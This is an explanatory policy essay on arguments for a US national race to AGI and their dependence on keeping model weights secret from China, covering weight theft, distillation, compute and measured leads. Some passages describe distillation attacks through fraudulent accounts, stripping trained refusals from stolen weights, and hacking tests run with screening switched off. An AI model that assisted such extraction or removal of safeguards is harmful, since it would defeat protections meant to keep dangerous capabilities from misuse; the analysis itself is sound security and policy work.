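# Arguments for a national race to advanced AI, and their assumption that model weights can be kept secret

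## What a country that leads in AI has to protect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. People disagree about exactly what would qualify, but several companies openly say they are trying to build it. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models of their time. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are American or belong to American firms. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are behind them.

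Some American strategists think the United States should treat AGI as a matter of national power and make a deliberate national effort, or sprint, to reach it before China does. The government could run a single project, like the one that built the atomic bomb, or leave the work to companies and help them with money, power stations and permits. A sprint is meant to win or keep a lead, which is the number of months a rival would need to match the leader's current best model. If an American lab finishes a model in December and a Chinese lab could not match it until the following August, the lead is eight months.

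Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for a national race to advanced AI in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. He was blunt about its weak point in the chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, which describes an AI model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". Anyone who can access the file can copy it, so a lead that took years to build could disappear in the time it takes to transfer the data.

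### Weights, training and running a model

A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of simple units, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The strength of each connection between two units is a learned number called a weight. Together, the model weights hold nearly everything the model has learned.

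The weights start out as random numbers. During training, the developers feed the model text, compare its guess at each next token with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers then refine the model in a shorter stage, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming. After that, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further.

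Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, is the same calculation without the adjustments. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, and inference at about two per weight for each token the model handles. Suppose developers trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. By that rule, training it took as much arithmetic as writing 45 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. If the model answered only one question, nearly all the arithmetic would have gone into training. But a company with a billion users would use as much arithmetic running the model as training it after only 45 answers per user. In practice, OpenAI divided its computing capacity in 2025 about evenly between research and training and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

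A thief who copies a model's weights can skip the training, and so doesn't need the training data, the research staff or the months of waiting. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard reference on weight theft, lists only two things the thief still needs, which are the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation into which the weights fit) and enough computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

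Copying a model's weights saves more than the cost of its training run, because the weights also contain the results of the research that led to it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. But labs use most of their research computing to find out what to train. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only some $500 million went to the final runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released.

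American labs do not publish the size of their model weight files, but Moonshot AI has made the weights of its Kimi K3 model public. The model's published description, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, and the chip maker AMD puts the whole file at about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary portable drive. A steady connection of one gigabit per second, which many households can buy, would transfer it in about three and a half hours. A well-guarded lab would hope to notice a transfer of that size, and RAND counts the large size of the weights as an advantage for the defender.

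AMD ran one copy of Kimi K3 on eight of its data-centre chips, which a university or a mid-sized company could afford. One copy is enough to study the model, strip out its safeguards, or use it on a few important problems, but nowhere near enough to supply a national economy. Epoch AI's survey of industry costs, *The finances of AI*, estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) at once on frontier models. A country that steals a model can run only as many agents as its own chips allow.

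### The other parts of a lead

Besides the weights, a leading country therefore has the algorithmic insights behind its models, the compute to train and run them, and the skill and infrastructure to use them. A rival can take some of these much more easily than others.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make training or running AI more effective. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and their preferences steer its further training. It helped turn programs that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions. Such insights can replace a great deal of hardware. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the RAND study of weights, reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language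 models fell by half about every eight months, or by nearly two-thirds each year.

A lab can keep its weights on a limited number of servers and watch them, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. Some of the most valuable insights are short. Experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Other insights are long, such as a training pipeline that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code.

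An insight such as a training recipe takes minutes to pass on, but a rival that learns it still has to find the data, engineers and chips, and then wait for the training run to finish. Judging by OpenAI's 2024 budget, the rival could avoid some of the $4.5 billion spent on everything other than final training runs, but would still have to pay for a final run of its own. It could then use the method again on later models. Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they provide only one model, which becomes outdated as the leader trains better ones.

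Compute, meaning the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models, cannot be copied. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, the industry's standard unit of comparison, and that these drew 1.9 gigawatts of electricity, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI rents most of this hardware from cloud companies. Epoch AI also estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Rivals can buy chips, rent them abroad or smuggle them, but a chip that goes to one user is unavailable to another, and governments can make chips harder to obtain, as the United States already does by restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

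The skill and infrastructure to use AI are the hardest part to measure. Some of this capacity is software. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface, web access, filters and links to other programs. Much more of it lies outside the AI industry, in hospitals, factories, ministries and armies that have to reorganise their work before a model is useful to them. Adoption figures suggest that this capacity varies widely between countries. In some, more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below ten per cent, although many of the same models are available there.

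Resilience, the capacity to absorb AI accidents and carry on, is the part of a lead with the least evidence behind it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues from scenarios rather than measurements that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound over time into a decisive competitive edge. Still, it seems safe to say that a spy cannot copy the working habits that make a country resilient onto a drive. The leader cannot acquire those habits quickly either, so they are hard to gain by racing.

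Measuring a lead only in months leaves out these differences. If a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips steals the leader's newest weights, the lead drops to zero by the definition above, because both now have the same model. But the leader can still run about ten times as many copies of it, and it keeps the staff and methods that will produce the next one.

### Partial copies, and copies that nobody can take back

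A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer of the weaker model sends the stronger one a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, but they object when a competitor does it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The attribution is Anthropic's own, and the company competes with these firms and favours tighter export controls.

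A distilled copy is incomplete because the student model learns only the abilities that the questions exercised. Distillation also needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot by itself advance the state of the art. The teacher's owner can close the rival's accounts once it spots them, but the rival keeps the answers it has already collected.

Stolen weights keep working because running them requires no contact with the company that made them. The company cannot make them useless the way it can a stolen password, by changing it. The theft also leaves the original file in place, so the company may not realise that a copy exists. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem with models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Websites can take down the files they host, but they cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded or posted elsewhere.

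Model weights have leaked on a small scale. RAND knows of one irreversible leak of a model that was near the top of the field at the time, and of a second that arguably qualifies. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, which had both already shared them with selected outsiders. But Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed case, up to December 2025, of anyone stealing weights from inside a lab's defences. This is weak reassurance, since a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet.

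### When the file can do research

Automated AI research would connect the parts of a lead, which have so far looked fairly separate. In this kind of research, AI systems build better AI systems with little human labour. For example, an agent might propose a change to a training method, write the code, run the test, read the results and decide what to try next. Aschenbrenner (2024) expects that hundreds of millions of AGIs doing this work could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into one year.

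The forecast may be far too high, but even a much smaller effect would change what a thief gets. Today, stolen weights provide one model, which becomes outdated. If that model could do AI research, the thief could also use it to find new algorithmic insights and build successors without hiring the people who built the original. Compute would then matter even more than it does now, because the number of artificial researchers and the number of experiments they could run would depend on the chips available. Situational Awareness treats the theft of such a model, just as progress begins to accelerate, as the worst case, in which any American lead would vanish.

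How hard it would be to steal a model's weights depends on who is trying. RAND defines five security levels for protecting weights, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. China is one of those states, so SL5 matters most in a race against it.

People who want the United States to race to advanced AI are proposing to spend enormous sums, and perhaps accept serious risks, for a lead. The most concentrated part of that lead is the model weights, which fit on a portable drive. How strong is the case for racing if the weights can't be kept secret?

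## The case for a sprint, and where it relies on security

When Leopold Aschenbrenner made his case for a sprint in June 2024, he wrote the need for secrecy into it. Most of the argument is in two chapters of Situational Awareness: the one on security, and *The Free World Must Prevail*, which explains what the lead is for. He did not number his premises, but there are five of them:

1. AGI is near. It could arrive around 2027, and AGIs that do AI research would soon afterwards produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts.
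2. Superintelligence is militarily decisive. A country with a lead of one to three years could defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons.
3. A US lead is available, because American labs have better methods than Chinese ones.
4. The United States can keep the lead, provided that it protects its model weights and algorithmic insights from foreign intelligence services.
5. A lead of one to two years leaves time to make superintelligence safe. A lead of one to two months does not.

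Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States must reach superintelligence first, and that it must start locking down its labs immediately.

Aschenbrenner supports the second premise with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, dug into prepared positions, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions and better tank sights.

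A lead of a year or two in AI could equal decades in weapons only if AI made weapons research much faster. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At a rate of a century per decade, a two-year lead in AI would be worth twenty years of weapons development, and a two-month lead would be worth twenty months. At the ordinary pace of weapons research, a two-year lead is worth two years, which rarely decides a war.

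Aschenbrenner located the American advantage mainly in algorithmic insights rather than compute. He thought China could probably make adequate AI chips in large numbers within a few years, and he pointed out that in a decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thought algorithmic insights could soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. Some people argue that a thief could not use such insights without years of hands-on experience. Aschenbrenner replied that Chinese labs already had the engineering skill for large training runs, and that somebody could pass on the rest in an hour's phone call.

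Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues that all the money and talent America invests in AI will come to nothing "if China or others can simply steal the model weights". He did not think this applied to the models of 2024, since stealing GPT-4 would have done little for China. In his view, the weights that matter will be those of a model that can automate AI research. But he thought the necessary defences would take years to build, and that only a government project could make them strong enough. He wanted algorithmic insights protected at once, because he predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and no public evidence settles whether he was right.

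Aschenbrenner also considers whether the United States could stay ahead after a leak by being faster in other ways, but he thinks this is far too risky. With equal models, China might win by building data centres faster and taking fewer precautions. Even if the United States finished a month or two ahead, it would have had no time for safety. Other countries, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, could also steal the same files.

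### What the Commission and Anthropic say about theft

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security, explicitly called for a sprint in November 2024. All twelve commissioners voted for its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners propose multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill the programme's orders before others.

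The recommendation does not address how to protect the weights or methods that the programme would produce. The Commission comes closest in its fifth recommendation, which would bar China-based investors from board seats and inside information at companies in strategic technologies. The Commission defends this partly as a way to reduce corporate espionage. The bar might keep an investor from learning a start-up's plans, but it would not prevent theft by a hacker or a bribed engineer.

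Two of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, explained the idea in an interview with Axios, *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Kuiken thought it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. On how to do it, he said, "We sort of left that to the executive branch." When Axios raised the fear that humans could lose control of AGI, he answered that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. His answer treats the question as a choice between the two governments, but both would have the capability if China copied the weights.

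Kuiken's comparison was about procurement. He described the bomb and the Moon landings as things the government achieved through contracts with industry. The commissioners may still have taken secrecy for granted, since the original Manhattan Project was secret. Aschenbrenner drew a lesson about secrecy from the same history. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, a material that can help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, had no published result to check against, and turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner says that mistake doomed the German bomb.

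The Commission has since changed its emphasis. It led its 2025 recommendations with quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) devotes a chapter to China's attempt to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". According to a Chinese-language summary, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commissioners want companies that export advanced chips to China to certify that the sales do not use up capacity that America needs. In these proposals, they also worry about Chinese weights used in the United States. They want independent security reviews before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) for sensitive purposes there.

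Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a more detailed argument for American leadership. It describes two possible versions of that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, and China puts its slightly weaker models to use faster. Anthropic prefers not to call the competition a race, because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. But the lead it hopes for matches Aschenbrenner's one to two years. Anthropic does not show how it arrived at this range, and says only that such a lead may be possible.

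Anthropic asks the US government to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, act against distillation by Chinese labs, and promote exports of American AI. It doesn't recommend any measures to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing model weights. This is surprising because the paper's predictions, if correct, would make such a theft more serious. Anthropic expects frontier models to help build their successors, and governments to field some new military capabilities within weeks of getting a model that has them. In the paper's first scenario, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for the equivalent of a 2028 American model, but if it stole the weights, it would have the model as soon as the file was copied. In the second scenario, Chinese military hackers break into critical infrastructure in most countries, but the paper doesn't mention them copying a model.

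Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, left the same gap in his statement to a Senate subcommittee five months earlier, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Its four recommendations cover chips, chipmaking equipment, remote access to computing and models, and voluntary standards for trusted AI. One innocent explanation is that both documents are about what governments should do, while Anthropic may see guarding its own weights as its own job, and it has published commitments on that elsewhere. Still, the company is asking for a national strategy whose success depends on how well it and its competitors do that job.

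Unlike the Commission, which is silent on the subject, other supporters of American leadership call for protecting American AI from theft. A 2026 report on automated AI research by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends guidelines for protecting model weights and a government facility for testing those guidelines. It also proposes more electricity and more data centres. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute made Chinese theft of American AI the main subject of his testimony to a House committee in April.

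### What the lead is for, and what a leak would leave

People want a lead in AI for different reasons, and a leak of model weights would damage some of their plans much more than others. Most of the arguments are based on one of four goals: military advantage, time for safety, denying compute to China, or faster adoption across the economy.

Military advantage is the main purpose of a sprint for the Commission and a central one for Aschenbrenner. How much of that advantage would survive a leak depends on how much equipment the leader has already built using the model. If an American model had designed a better missile interceptor and factories had already built ten thousand of them, a thief who copied the model could get similar designs but would still have to build the factories and the interceptors. But hacking needs almost no new equipment. If a government can field a new hacking capability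 within weeks of getting a model, as Anthropic expects, so can a government that steals the model. A theft would therefore do the most damage when the leader has a powerful new model but has not yet built much with it. This is when Aschenbrenner fears a theft.

A lead meant to provide time for safety is even more fragile. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be able to "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months at a critical point to check that it can trust and control its systems. A leader two years ahead would still be eighteen months ahead after the pause, but one only two months ahead would end up four months behind. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead, so a six-month pause might use up the lead even without any theft.

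The leader would also have to know that its lead was real. Because a theft can go unnoticed, a government could believe it was two years ahead when its rival was already running the same model. Even suspecting a theft would make it reluctant to pause. So besides keeping its weights secret, the leader needs good reason to believe they are secret, which is harder to get.

A leak would also undermine Aschenbrenner's plan for ending the race. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he wants it to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for agreeing to rules against the spread of dangerous AI. He thinks China would accept because it would know it had lost. If China had stolen the model's weights, it would have much less reason to accept. And if weaker states had stolen them too, a deal between the United States and China would no longer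 be enough to prevent the spread.

A leak of model weights would do less damage to the goal of denying China compute than to the other goals that depend on secrecy or control, because chips can't be copied by downloading them. Chhabra said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. By another estimate, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. This evidence comes from a company that campaigns for the controls, but it suggests that Aschenbrenner overestimated Chinese chipmaking and that the United States would keep more of its advantage after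 a leak than he feared.

Compute matters most if models can do AI research, a possibility American policymakers already take seriously. Goujon and Reynolds's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by Rhodium Group this December, puts recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) at the center of the debate over chip controls. After a leak of model weights, chips would be one of the few things still separating the two countries, so the argument for controlling them would be stronger.

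But chip controls also make theft more attractive. Mahmood (2026) argues that because China is weak in capital, talent and semiconductors, it increasingly has to compete by illegitimate means. If he is right, tightening the controls gives Chinese intelligence more reason to steal model weights, because a stolen model saves the training compute that the controls restrict. A government that tightens the controls without securing the weights therefore leaves a more valuable target unprotected.

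Faster adoption depends least on secrecy, because a foreign spy cannot undo a nurse's training or a factory's redesign. A leak would still help the rival, perhaps a great deal. Chhabra told the Senate that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice as large as America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large. A country with that much industry could gain more from a stolen model than the country that trained it.

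Adoption also makes weights harder to protect. To serve customers around the world, a lab has to run its models on many servers in many places, and Anthropic wants the United States to export more American AI. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says he thinks data centres that run a model for users need the same protection as those that train it, since a thief can take the weights from either. He worries that labs will have weaker security at the data centres that serve users.

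### Whether a small lead becomes dominance

The military and safety arguments both assume that a modest lead in models brings a very large advantage in the world. Some people who want America to lead doubt this. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper by USCC researchers, argues that China's open models and its manufacturing strengthen each other. Cheap models spread through factories, logistics and robotics, producing real-world gains that American labs cannot easily match, even if their models keep scoring higher on tests. Chhabra similarly warned the Senate that America could sprint ahead on models and "still lose the marathon" through slow adoption.

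American companies' choices give some support to this doubt, since a lead of several months has not been enough to make them buy only American models. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the best models in performance. The committee also thinks that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models.

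Anthropic agrees that fast adoption could outweigh a deficit in model quality, but it still ranks quality first because better models are a main reason people adopt AI. It also noted in May that large companies used Chinese open models less than the best closed ones, which can be true even if the Chinese models are widely used.

Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would be unlike any product on the market today. He argues in Situational Awareness that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but could not make up for a rival's billions of artificial scientists working day and night on every kind of weapon. Robots would build more robots and factories, so even a large industrial advantage like China's would not last. He thinks improved sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable a rival's nuclear forces, and that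 a lead of just months could be decisive if progress were fast enough. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction could slow this progress.

The market evidence cannot refute Aschenbrenner's claim, because it concerns models much less capable than the ones he describes. But the Gulf War does not establish his claim either. The coalition won with equipment that it had spent decades designing, building and training people to use. A country two years ahead in AI would have to turn ideas into working weapons before its rival caught up. That seems quite plausible for software, such as hacking tools. For submarines, interceptors or factories, it depends on how quickly robots can build things, and Aschenbrenner offers a forecast of this but little evidence for it.

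Other critics challenge the first premise. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) disputed that AGI could arrive by 2027. Aschenbrenner had compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of the same size. Kannegieter answered that language models could not really reason. He noted that GPT-4 could not reliably multiply long numbers, and that the best model scored 43 per cent on a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84 per cent. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that work like theirs would be automated by about 2060.

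Later events have weakened that part of his case, and sceptics about near-term AGI now need a different argument. By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, which takes skilled people a great deal of reasoning. Anthropic reports that, with access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025.

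Kannegieter's other argument, which does not depend on what models can do, is that leaders who believe a contest is existential and will end within a few years can justify almost anything. His example was the domino theory, the belief that if one country fell to communism its neighbours would follow, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam. A supporter of the sprint can fairly reply that some threats really are urgent and that underestimating one of those is also a mistake, but this makes it more important to check each premise before acting on the conclusion.

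### How the premises fit together

Together, the five premises give a reason to race, at least for someone who trusts the United States with superintelligence more than China and sees no workable agreement between them. Aschenbrenner argues for both positions. He considers a treaty unstable because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage in months. But some of his premises undermine each other.

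The first and fourth conflict most directly. If AGI is only three years away, there is good reason to hurry but little time to build defences that take many years. Fifteen years would be plenty of time to build them, but there would be much less reason to sprint. The argument works best if AGI comes soon and the defences are ready before it arrives. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought the labs were nowhere near on track for that.

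A sprint could also make the fourth premise harder to satisfy. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner takes some comfort from his belief that China's leaders had not yet understood how important AGI would be, and so had not yet directed their full espionage effort at the labs. A public programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would show them its importance. The Commission's proposal would invite stronger attacks on the labs, and it provides no defence against them.

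An invented example shows how much the case for a sprint depends on the fourth premise. Suppose that without a sprint, American labs would reach AGI in 2031 and Chinese labs in 2032. A sprint brings the American date forward to 2029. If the weights stay secret and China keeps to its schedule, the American lead grows from one year to three. If Chinese spies copy the weights within a month, the lead shrinks to a month, and China gets AGI about three years earlier than it would have on its own. The spies might also succeed without a sprint. In that case the United States would have the same one-month lead in 2031, with two more years to prepare for such a close race.

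In both versions, a sprint followed by a quick theft leaves the United States with a smaller lead and less time for safety than if it had not sprinted. The example leaves out the US advantage in compute, which would remain after a theft, and the economic benefits of having AGI two years earlier. Someone who cares mainly about adoption or chips could therefore still favour a sprint even if the weights leaked, but it would be much harder to favour one for the sake of a decisive military advantage or a margin for safety.

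Aschenbrenner writes that if the United States gets close to superintelligence while its model weights can still be stolen, it will have to choose between pressing ahead, which would hand superintelligence to China, and waiting for its defences, which risks losing its lead. He therefore argues for starting on security early, and accepts that this might slow research by about 10 per cent. He does not say which option he would choose if the defences were late.

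## What a thief would gain, and how much of the lead would remain

If Chinese intelligence copied the best American model today, China would gain about half a year, because Chinese models now trail American ones by roughly that much. The loss to the United States is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many copies China could run, what it used them for, and how quickly the American lab could pull ahead again.

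### The gap in models

Measuring a lead requires forecasting when the rival will catch up. Most published estimates instead measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is today. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated the gap both ways just after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. The forward-looking figure was several months longer.

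The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, uses a statistical method called item response theory, as do Epoch AI and scaling01. The method assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, choosing the values that best predict the actual scores. This puts models that took different tests on one scale, so an analyst can look up when an American model first reached the level of a new Chinese one. CAISI has done this for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for a model from another Chinese developer.

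Other estimates are informed guesses. Zvi Mowshowitz gives his own in *On Kimi K3*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats a range from internal discussions at DeepSeek, which The Information first reported.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
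| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, looking back | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Time for Moonshot or Z.ai to match Claude Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 8.8 |
| thezvi | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4, probably 6 |
| DeepSeek researchers, in Parekh | October 2026 | Best models of both countries | 3 to 6 |

The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could grow to nine months if American labs completely stopped Chinese ones from training on their models' answers. This may have started to happen. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November but has not done so, partly because American safeguards have improved.

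Some comparisons make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. But a percentage is hard to turn into months, and it depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 91 and 93 per cent on graduate-level science questions, but 42 and 80 per cent on rewriting programs in another programming language.

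The gap in hacking is especially disputed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on important tests only ten weeks later, though most of those tests did not measure hacking. The British and American governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, found K3 well below the newest American models at hacking in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

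These figures are all based on released models, and a thief could gain more by taking an unreleased one. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Mowshowitz also remarks that "the months are denser now", meaning that a month brings more progress than it used to, so a six-month lead in 2026 is a larger difference in ability than it was in 2024.

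A country without a strong AI industry would probably gain only a few months by stealing a model's weights. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. As long as developers keep publishing their best weights, Iran, for example, could download a model nearly as good as the stolen one for free a few months later.

### Running the copy

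Any government should be able to run a single copy of a stolen model, since eight chips are enough to run Kimi K3. Running millions of copies takes a national supply of chips, and chip supply is where China is weakest.

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that supply by adding up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad. The total was equivalent to 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), a little over an eighth of the world's supply. A separate ChinaTalk estimate worked backwards from what Chinese models would need and came to almost the same number.

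Epoch AI used customs records and production data to estimate where the world's chips have gone. According to its *Geopolitics of AI* page, it found in October that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 per cent was in China, a ratio of about seven to one. This figure includes chips made in China but, unlike ChinaTalk's, excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

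More than a third of the compute that ChinaTalk counted is in foreign data centres. A spy agency that put a stolen American model there would take a considerable risk, because the owner of the servers might notice it. Chinese companies may also lose much of this compute, because a US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large-scale Chinese access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

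Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. About half of that comes from Chinese-made chips, and ChinaTalk is unsure whether they perform to specification. Engineers would also need time to adapt a model built for American hardware to run efficiently on the Chinese chips.

But these totals may understate how many copies China could run. They measure arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, but running a model also requires a chip to read the weights from memory quickly. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It has only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best chip of the time, but a lot of memory bandwidth. According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than an H100 for running models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as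 only 224,000 H100-equivalents in the total. If each counted as a full H100, the total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. Other chips, including American ones, would need similar corrections, so this is only a rough indication that China is better equipped to use a stolen model than to train its own.

### Removing the safeguards and learning from the model

A thief would need few chips to remove a model's safeguards. Labs usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs to screen its inputs and outputs. A thief who copies only the weights does not get the screening programs. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but CAISI warns that people who run a model on their own servers can get around them, and that methods exist to remove them altogether.

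CAISI's hacking tests give an idea of what a thief would gain. It tested Mythos Preview, with the screening switched off, on a set of known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it could. It scored 57 per cent of the available points, while GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. If Chinese hackers had stolen Mythos Preview in July, they would have had a much better tool than any open-weight model available that week. They could have attacked important targets with relatively few running copies, so China's shortage of chips would have done little to protect those targets.

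The thief can also use the stolen model to improve its own models. It can train them on an unlimited number of the stolen model's answers, and the lab can't stop this by closing an account. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers say that American labs now give weaker answers to accounts they suspect, but the labs can't do that to a copy in someone else's data centre. The thief can also train the stolen model further, for example on military data, for far less than training one from scratch would cost.

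A thief who stole only the weights would not have the training data or the training code, and would not learn which of the lab's experiments had failed. To build a better model, the thief would still need researchers to rediscover the lab's methods or spies to steal them, and enough chips to use those methods.

### When the stolen model can do research

A stolen model that can do AI research would help the thief with the part that the weights leave out. Such models already speed up work at the labs. METR, an independent evaluator to which Anthropic gave internal data, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the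 next twelve months. The estimate is partly subjective and covers one lab, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A shortage of chips limits the use of a stolen model for AI research more than any other use. A thief with few chips has to divide them between running copies of the model as researchers, running those researchers' experiments, and training the next model.

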